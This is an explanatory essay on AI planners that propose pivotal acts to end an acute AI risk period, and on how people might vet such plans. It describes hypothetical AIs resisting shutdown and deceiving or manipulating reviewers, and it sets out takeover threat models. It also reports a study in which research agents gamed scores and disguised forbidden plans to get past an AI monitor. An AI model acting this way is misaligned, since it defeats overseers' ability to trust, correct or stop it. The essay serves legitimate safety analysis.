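# AI systems that recommend high-impact plans to end an acute risk period, and how people could vet them before execution

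## An AI that proposes and people who decide

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence expect a period in which a single mistake by any one of several companies or governments could destroy civilization. Several of them have considered using AI to end the danger. An AI system would propose a plan, and people would read it, question it and decide whether to carry it out. The AI would take no action of its own. People could then use an intelligence greater than theirs while keeping a veto over what it proposes. Critics reply that the veto protects people only as far as they can tell a good plan from a disastrous one, and that they may no longer be able to do so at about the point where plans become powerful enough to help.

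The proposal runs as follows:

1. People state a goal, such as making sure that nobody can build an AI that destroys civilization.
2. The *planner*, an AI system that searches for plans and outputs them without executing them, looks for a course of action that would reach the goal. It predicts what each candidate would cause from its *world model*, a representation of how the world works.
3. The planner outputs a *plan*: a sequence of actions, in writing, that people or machines could carry out.
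4. *Reviewers*, who may have other AI systems to help them, question the plan. They may also put it through *screening*, a fixed test, rule or classifier that passes or rejects plans.
5. People approve the plan or reject it. If they approve, someone takes the first steps.

*Review* is the whole process of examining a plan before anyone executes it, and a *false pass* is a dangerous plan that passes review. The planner might return a *treaty plan* (a verified international halt to dangerous AI development), a *research plan* (a new method for making AI systems safe) or a *technology plan* (a new technology such as fast whole-brain emulation, running a scanned human brain as software). The way people question the planner varies. In personal notes signed "Eli", the AI uses a model of the user to pick out the consequences that would upset the user most, and shows those.

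### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

*Acute risk period* is the usual name for the time when a single act or accident could destroy civilization. On a broad reading, such acts include nuclear war. Writers on AI mostly mean the danger that somebody builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) with the wrong aims.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made early use of the phrase "acute risk period" in its December fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2017). Its staff reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. They argued that nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to work it out. That stability is impossible while artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) may cause a catastrophe within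 decades, because people who make irreversible decisions under such time pressure will probably make terrible ones. The acute risk period therefore has to end first. MIRI expected this to take some new technology, and thought the most likely source was an AGI that people direct to a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* later explained that the appeal described how things might go if they went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI, as some readers had thought.

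Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already supplied a term for an action that ends the acute risk period. *Pivotal act*, a 2015 entry on the online reference site Arbital, defines a *pivotal act* as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people use the term to mean an act that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world.

The entry calls this definition "guarded", meaning that people will want to stretch it and shouldn't. Someone who wants a grant for a paper on driverless trucks can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to AI. That argument doesn't make the paper pivotal under this definition. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, don't qualify either, because neither would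 solve the problem of making AI safe. An AI that scanned fifty human researchers and ran the copies at ten thousand times normal speed would qualify, because the copies would get more than eight hundred years to work on AI safety for each month that passed outside. They might still fail, but they would have a much better chance than fifty people working at normal speed with little time.

An act must change the odds of a good outcome substantially to count as pivotal. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and the first ace ends the game. Shifting the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

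*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people now apply the term "pivotal act" to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the comments, one defender of the term says a delay can count if someone has a second plan that turns it into a lasting win, so six years is enough if that plan needs six years. Another participant would rather drop the term. He argues that it sends people looking for single heroic actions, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening in many places and adding layers of defence. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* similarly argues that an institution does damage merely by being willing to carry out a pivotal act, and that humanity should make the large change without getting all of it from one person, organisation or AI. Defenders of pivotal acts answer that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process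 leads to safety without some large deliberate step.

This is mostly a disagreement about strategy, and an AI planner could in principle recommend a hundred modest, coordinated steps as readily as a single dramatic one. Either way, somebody has to show that the plan would end the acute risk period, because many plans sound helpful but would not end it.

### From tool AI to safe plan identification

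In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the idea of an AI that only advises as an objection to the institute, now called MIRI. As he understood it, the institute hoped to build an AI that would reshape the world according to a carefully designed measure of human good. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, arguing that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He thought something like Google Maps would be much safer. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it.

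Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" by what each does after calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a fixed data set *D*. The agent executes *A*, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, reporting what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also scored well. Neither of the tool's two instructions, to calculate and to summarize, tells it to use the summary to maximize anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. His idea that such a tool could also help people think through AI safety itself, perhaps well enough to make the earlier work on it moot, is already an outline of a research plan.

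Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that describing Karnofsky's tool in plain English hid most of the difficulty. The tool had four parts that nobody knew how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that finds a good plan without checking every possible plan, and one that explains the result. Even explaining a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is hard, because the true explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because it codes for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted, and would be taking the advice on faith. Yudkowsky still allowed that an advisory AI might turn out to be the best idea. He had also thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's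 suggestion, but admitted that he hadn't got far in stating it precisely.

Karnofsky expected AI to naturally take the form of tools, since most software he knew of worked that way. Yudkowsky pointed to software that goes unnoticed and acts without asking for approval, such as a car's stability control. The leading AI systems of 2026 support Yudkowsky's point, because they routinely act by themselves for long stretches. Developers who want an AI that only proposes now have to build it that way deliberately and keep it that way.

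The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the options their standard names in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarized for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next, and a *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of long-range aims. Bostrom noted that a genie could offer a preview of what it is about to do. He also thought that people who planned to keep a genie under heavy physical containment might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions. A planner that outputs blueprints is close to what the present proposal needs.

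Grace was unsure how much a preview would add, because the AI has to leave nearly everything about the future out of a short conversation. If it predicts that the user might object to a detail, it can point that detail out. But if it is wrong about what the user values and doesn't know where, it can't tell which details matter. In her notes on the rest of the chapter, *Superintelligence 16*, she was more hopeful about avoiding deception. A program can search for a plan that would work if people followed it, or for words that would get people to act. Searching for words rewards persuasion. Searching for a workable plan creates no pressure to hide its repellent parts, because the plan can score highly even if nobody would ever approve it, though readers may still miss those parts.

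By 2016 the problem had a compact statement. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, considered a "Task AGI", which is roughly Bostrom's genie: an AI that follows human orders of limited scope. Its users have to communicate enough, through examples, instructions and answers to its questions, for three things to hold:

- (a) the AI can identify outcomes in which the task is done;
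- (b) it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching some such outcome without bad side effects;
- (c) the user can verify, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

For the treaty plan, (a) means recognizing a world in which the halt holds, and (b) means finding a way to get there without, for instance, starting a war. Part (c) is a separate requirement, because a planner could satisfy (a) and (b) perfectly and still give its users no good reason to trust its excellent plan. Yudkowsky posed the problem without offering a solution, and he set aside others, including how to build the AI and how to keep it open to correction.

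People disagreed from the start about how much human checking is practical. In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky describes a genie that reports its plans and their probable consequences, and acts only after people have checked them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that a system which needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision will soon become impractical. He would have the AI predict what people would say and consult them only occasionally. Yudkowsky thinks it is much easier to build an AI that asks than one that predicts people well enough to make asking unnecessary. Asking looks manageable for a handful of decisions on which civilization depends, but less so if carrying out the plan requires thousands more.

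### How a recommendation can be dangerous

An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that differ from those its developers and users intended. It need not be malicious. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) gives the example of a system built to execute whatever plans it predicts will lead to a cancer cure soon. The system might work out that the surest method is to kidnap people for experiments, while making backups of itself and resisting being shut down. Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence would not correct the aim, because intelligence can serve almost any goal. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), in a point-by-point reply, found much of Yudkowsky's case too full of jargon to judge but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

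The cancer system resists shutdown because it can't cure anything while switched off, not because anyone gave it the goal of staying on. It would resist for the same reason if its task were to prove theorems or make paperclips. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same means, such as gaining resources and preventing interference, serve very different goals. In the version that Caplan quotes, an AI that maximizes paperclips doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use. The claim may also apply to planners with no aims of their own. *Tools versus agents* argues that almost any plan would go better with the planner there to oversee it, so a planner that ranks plans by efficiency will favour those that keep people coming back to it. Some writers conclude that the search for effective plans is itself dangerous.

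An AI might propose a plan that would be disastrous to follow. One possible reason is that the AI is misaligned and chose the plan, or its wording, to get something its users would refuse. According to Eli's notes, an AI that is working against the person who questions it has ample opportunity to deceive, so questioning it offers little protection.

A planner that intends no harm may also recommend something harmful. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky includes an example he took from a commenter. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient believes it and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, which satisfies the request as worded. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted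 to follow the instructions. Eli worries about a subtler case, in which a plan's consequences all look good to its reviewers but the plan is a moral catastrophe in some respect that none of them can recognize.

A plan can also be dangerous because it works as intended for the wrong people. Bostrom observed that someone could misuse an oracle that works as intended. The Arbital entry notes that users of a Task AGI face temptation for as long as they have it, since they can always give it another order. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues more generally, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, that deeper understanding brings technologies with more power both to improve the world and to damage it. Fast brain emulation would give its owner an enormous workforce, whatever the owner wanted it for. Reviewers could check such a plan line by line and find no mistake,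 because the danger lies in who holds it.

A review that catches one of these dangers can miss the others. For example, an AI that honestly describes its plan can still be wrong about what people value, and someone could steal a plan even if it has no unwanted side effects. By assumption, the reviewers could not have devised the plan themselves, and they may have little time to check it. It is unclear whether people can adequately check a plan powerful enough to end the acute risk period.

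## What a plan would have to achieve

A plan that ends the acute risk period has to work even on people who don't want to cooperate. If six companies or governments can each build a superintelligence that kills everyone, persuading five of them to stop does little good. The effect has to last, or at least give people time to find something that will. People also need to be able to carry out the plan in the time they have, which excludes some plans that would work given fifty years. And the planner has to supply something people lacked, because otherwise they should have avoided the risk of building it.

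Meeting all these conditions at once is hard. Treaties take years to negotiate, for example, and faster ways of stopping an unwilling government tend to be much more dangerous. Yudkowsky has argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could produce a plan that meets them all.

### The argument that no weak act is enough

In a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo about the difficulty of making AI safe, Yudkowsky estimated that, at best, only a handful of actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. During that period, those few could choose not to scale their systems to a destructive level. Once that period ended, too many others would have the code, so one of the first actors would need to use its AGI to prevent the catastrophe before then. Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, was unsure about both the timing and the geopolitics.

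Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, gives the full argument. Yudkowsky argues that there is a deadline because GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would postpone the deadline, but weaker ones would eventually catch up unless hardware and software stopped improving completely, everywhere. A cautious developer can't solve this by building only a weak, safe system, because that would not stop a careless competitor (his usual example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to carry out a pivotal act, with an AGI strong enough for the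 job, while few others have one.

Many people hope for what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act". It would stop every other dangerous AGI, and people could not do it without AI, but the AI performing it would be too weak to do serious harm even if it had the wrong aims. Yudkowsky says that no such act exists. People can't do the task themselves today because the actors they need to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. They would therefore be relying on a system that can work out things they were not close to working out themselves, and such a system would no longer be too weak to do serious harm.

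His standard example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs. He neither recommends nor intends this, so he can use it to discuss how much power is needed without having to defend a real proposal. He calls the example a mild overestimate of that power. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, one that would be easier to get an AI to do safely, but that every act strong enough to qualify, including that one, is currently politically unacceptable. He also uses the GPU example to test proposals for safe AI, by asking whether the resulting system could shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks the system would usually be either too weak to do this, and so too weak to end the danger, or strong enough to do it but no longer easy to make safe.

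The argument rather quickly concludes that people could not work out how to do this from the fact that they have not done it. Sometimes people know what to do but lack the votes, inspectors or money. Yudkowsky reasonably counts other actors' opposition as part of the difficulty, but a planner might overcome that opposition with something much less powerful than the ability to destroy all GPUs. Many AI systems, each no cleverer than a good engineer, could also together do a century of engineering in a year. People could not do that much work in that time, although they might understand every piece of it.

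In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano expects early systems to carry out impressive projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large collaborations, which at first would include many humans. Yudkowsky doubts that skills learned in safe, easily repeated practice would carry over to a task too large to allow a thousand failed attempts. Christiano thinks this objection ignores the kind of system people are likely to build.

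### The treaty plan

The planner might recommend a treaty, and people have already drafted one without its help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, contains a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover some models that are far from the largest, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

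Neither superpower would trust the other to comply, so the coalition would have to find existing AI chips through supply-chain records, intelligence agencies, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, then track each new chip from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (widely used AI chips, which cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

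The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They make an exception because better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough. A single discovery can also shorten that time by years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of it through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

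The coalition would disrupt the work of actors who refuse to join, first with export controls, then with sanctions, and if necessary with stronger measures. Enforcement matters because partial pauses don't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might gain about six months by pausing alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They want a halt that can continue for decades. It would end when, among other conditions, researchers had a many-year record of solving AI safety problems and broadly agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

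Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will did not exist. A planner that only recommended this treaty would be telling people what they already knew. To be useful, it would have to supply something the treaty lacks, such as a tamper-proof way for a chip to report what it is doing, so that governments would not have to admit foreign inspectors. It might also find a sequence of small concessions that each government would accept at every stage. Scher and colleagues already propose introducing the treaty step by step.

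The longest possible halt may not be the best one to recommend. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and all new training pauses for a time. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the two countries were worse, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build a superintelligence in secret.

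In the discussion of the scenario, one critic argues that it fails if a researcher publishes an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He would restrict what researchers may tell each other and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant points out that both governments would then know any such algorithm, and either could run it in secret. One of the scenario's authors is open to tighter restrictions but thinks they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. All three want to slow AI down but disagree about whether secrecy would make a slowdown safer. A planner would have to settle that question or find a plan that works either way.

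By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on training, a count of its chips or a foreign inspector. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's coverage shows that no written statement from the talks included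 this agreement. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the confidence-building measures with which Scher and colleagues would begin.

### Evidence that would change decision-makers' minds

If political will is missing, people might ask the planner for a plan to create it. In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested two pivotal acts of this sort. One was to monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to frighten the key decision-makers into slowing progress. He predicted that Yudkowsky would think neither was pivotal enough.

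*AGI Ruin* dismisses a similar idea. Yudkowsky imagines someone releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He writes that this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later, or some open-source group from doing so a year later if somebody managed to stop Facebook.

This is a good objection to the hope that better public debate will be enough, but it applies less to a specific experiment. Suppose an AI planner designed a test showing that a common training method produces AI systems that hide their aims, and any government's scientists could repeat it. People could then check the result without having to trust the planner's arguments. The planner would contribute the experiment's design and perhaps the insight about where to look.

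Even so, evidence helps only if people act on it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would act. Christiano is less sure. He lists convincing demonstrations of risk among the useful things AI could provide, but he thinks governments and companies might well react uselessly even if everyone agreed about the risk. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the Covid pandemic made him less confident. If a planner supplied only evidence, people would still need a treaty plan or something like it.

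### The research plan

A research plan would describe a new method for preventing misaligned AI, and might include code and a series of experiments. Ngo also proposed this kind of research as a pivotal act, with an AI making progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought it seemed less dangerous than many alternatives because it mostly requires solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. An AI trained mainly to answer questions might understand science better than people do but lack the long-term memory and persistent motivation it would need to take over.

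Yudkowsky thought alignment research was close to the worst task to give an AI. The AI would have to think in great detail about how to write AI code and about human psychology, and he considered both subjects more dangerous than physical engineering. People could trust an AI with that work only if it were already aligned, so he preferred a task that needed less trust. He told Ngo that if an AI could save the world just by proving a theorem that a machine could check, he would drop everything else to pursue that, but he knew of no such theorem.

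Scher and colleagues share some of his doubts. They think early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones might manage it but would be riskier to build. Christiano expects AI to become very useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI systems can double the overall pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

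Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery of the user, power-seeking, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, read its score and tried again. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code, but were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

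For each benchmark (a standard test), the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 would therefore get 0.5. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

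The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience of safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

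Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the 39 ended up among the reported methods.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and in about 60 hours raised that model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

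These results partly support Christiano, because AI systems that people can run without catastrophe already do some kinds of alignment research well, which is more than Yudkowsky's argument would lead one to expect. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and they warn that the results may not extend to research whose success is hard to judge, which is the kind the research plan needs. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over would pass every benchmark, and people would not learn that the method had failed until it was too late to try another.

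The same results complicate the treaty plan. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before AI can do much of the work of developing AI, because after that a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Training a model to behave better uses many of the same skills as training it to be more capable.

A research plan alone also doesn't stop people who ignore it. Most developers would probably adopt the new method if it added no expense or delay and made AI products better. But a developer in a race might not adopt it if it took an extra six months, and the research plan would then also need a treaty or a safe AI with a long lead.

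### The technology plan

Whole-brain emulation is the usual example of a technology plan. The AI would work out how to scan a brain in enough detail, what to record, and how to run the result as software. It would not have to settle any question about human values, because the emulated people would bring their own. The plan also keeps the AI closer to physical engineering, which Yudkowsky considers less dangerous than alignment research, though still lethally dangerous.

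Emulated researchers would need a way to stop a rival even if they had the centuries of thinking time in the Arbital example. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggests emulating some wise people at high speed and trusting them to turn themselves into something that could prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. This would leave the hard decisions to the emulations instead of the planner, and the rest of humanity would have to trust the emulations with enormous power. The scenario's author worries in the same discussion that people with enhanced intelligence might race towards superintelligence faster, which emulations could also do.

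A less exotic plan would use defensive technology to make the world harder to attack, rather than stop others from building dangerous AI. People would, for instance, fix software, detect new diseases early and produce vaccines quickly. Petrini and Erkers built a scenario around "d/acc", which means speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, after interviewing Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and others. In such a plan, the AI might contribute little more than a huge amount of competent work. Defence has the great advantage of not needing the attacker's consent, and reviewers could check many of the pieces separately.

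Scher and colleagues don't think defence would be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defenders would eventually prevail, there may be a dangerous period first, because an AI that can break into critical computer systems could arrive before they have all been secured. A superintelligence might also invent new kinds of weapon. Defenders would have to cope with every one of these threats, and Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would defeat them. That is a strong argument against relying on defence permanently, but defence looks much better as a way to give people more time to negotiate a treaty or do research.

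### Many modest measures

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects the idea that any single act has to be decisive. He argues that aligned AI systems could shorten the period of risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He doesn't spell out what this free energy is, but it could plausibly include insecure computers and neglected ways of making money. If well-behaved AI systems had already secured the computers and taken the profits, a new misaligned AI would find few easy ways to become powerful. Each step would reduce the danger a little, and none would need a plan beyond human understanding.

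Christiano also thinks that looking for a single decisive act leads people towards bad ones. A company strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could impose anything else it liked, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that ordinary policy work would need unusual success to achieve the same restrictions, but he gives it a much better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

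*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* goes further and questions whether people need a plan. A plan makes sense when failure is nearly certain unless several unlikely things go right, as when someone starts a company. According to the playbook, humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little more effort than it makes now, so each helpful measure simply adds to that chance.

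How much modest measures can achieve probably depends on how much time people get. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025) sorts the possibilities by political will. It predates the AI 2040 Plan A scenario, which Ryan Greenblatt also co-wrote, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. In his 2025 paper, Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on the problem. In Plan D, most of the company doesn't care, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

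These are one person's guesses, but they imply that if governments cared enough, most of the danger could disappear without anyone finding a superhuman plan. Nobody can count on governments caring that much, and Greenblatt himself thinks people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D. Both aim to hand the safety work over to AI systems, in Plan C within months. People who took that route would not have to approve one enormous plan, but they would soon be relying on the judgement of AI systems for many smaller ones.

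## Why a search for effective plans finds dangerous ones

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI that only proposes plans is safer than one that carries them out. Ngo described several planners that he thought might be safe, and Yudkowsky explained why he expected each to be dangerous. Yudkowsky later asked people not to treat any one of his replies as his main argument, because what he stresses depends on what the other person doubts.

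Yudkowsky thinks of planning as a search. Let *p* be a plan, *f(p)* the outcome it would lead to, and *s(f(p))* a score for that outcome. A planner is anything that finds a *p* with a high score. It might compare many candidates or, like a cat catching a mouse, rely on habits tuned by past failures.

Ngo wondered whether a planner had to work towards outcomes at all, since the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognizes objects, does impressive work without seeming to pursue anything. Yudkowsky replied that there is a reason no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. He thought a planner that ignores outcomes was a contradiction in terms, because a plan is a route to some outcome.

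### A planner that only writes

Ngo suggested a system that writes down its plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show them. He considered a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines and describes them as DNA sequences, and saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending the sequences straight to a laboratory and its users reading them and typing them into an email.

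Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's objection would be about training. If people train a planner by rating its plans, it may learn to produce plans that get good ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner would be steering towards getting somebody to click "approve". But he asked Ngo to suppose that people avoided this problem and got exactly what they asked for. The planner would still output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them, and the search would do nothing to protect whatever the score leaves out.

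Yudkowsky imagined a malfunctioning time machine that has no thoughts or desires and emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. He used this example to stop people thinking about the AI's motives. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine's output may kill them, because the link between their deaths and the paperclips is a fact about the world. The idea came from his unpublished story about a consistent time loop that ends up killing the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise not have kept the loop open long enough.

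A time machine is more powerful than any planner, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. It could pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery, which a superintelligence could do only by rigging the draw. The time machine example shows that a source of plans can be deadly without wanting anything, but not that real planners are like this, because the machine by definition chooses among all possible outputs and ranks them only by how many paperclips result. People can also refuse a written plan. The email with the DNA sequences is as dangerous as the direct order only if the people typing it don't understand it.

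### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo next described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. People could give it a hypothetical situation. Its plan would work in that situation, but the planner would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that cares only about imaginary problems was a coherent thing to build, and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce one. Natural selection favored people who spread their genes, but it produced people who mostly care about other things. Training an AI on imaginary problems might similarly produce one that cares about more than those problems. A plan that would kill its users in the imaginary world might also kill them in the real one. Anyone could also turn the system into the dangerous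 kind of planner, without changing its internals, by giving it the real world as the situation to plan for.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the moderator, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed but said that one line of code outside the planner would remove the difference.

People who want to end the acute risk period will have to ask about the real world. Diplomats might learn something from a treaty plan for two invented superpowers, but not what China will accept next year. Yudkowsky's concession still matters, because a planner that treats even the real world as a puzzle has no reason to tailor its plan to get past reviewers.

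### Ninety-nine percent on the problem

Ngo then asked whether people could design a planner to spend 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He meant that one kind of thinking might greatly outweigh the other, not that the AI would have two separate parts. Yudkowsky had already compared this hope to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and trying to keep only the good. He now said that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that this share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill them.

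The total amount of thinking a planner puts into getting people to agree matters more than the percentage. If it does the equivalent of a thousand years of engineering, 1 percent of that is ten years, which is ample time to work out a deception. Human consultants surely spend more than 1 percent of a project on getting the client to agree, and they usually do no harm. But their clients rely on the consultants' decency and on being able to understand the proposals, and people may not be able to rely on either with a superhuman planner.

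Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about how easily training could produce an AI that is superhuman at engineering but not at handling people. Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought someone could build one in principle, but that the first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably drive blue ones too. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward an engineering AI would get from understanding people, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never rewarded people for building nuclear power plants. They gained that ability as a by-product of selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. Still, he counted a purely engineering AI among the more plausible miracles that could save humanity.

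That miracle would help much more with some plans than with others. An AI that understands brains and microscopes and knows little about politics might produce a technology plan, but it could not produce a treaty plan. That would take an AI that can predict which offer will win over a hostile government, and such an AI can probably also predict which wording will win over a reviewer.

### A plan drawn at random

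Rob Bensinger turned the claim that the danger lies in the plans themselves into a thought experiment, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, with shorter plans likelier to come up. All they know about it is that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger claims that if they then pressed a button to execute the plan, it would very probably kill everyone. He gives these reasons:

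1. The goal is so hard that reaching it usually requires a great deal of knowledge and technological power, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
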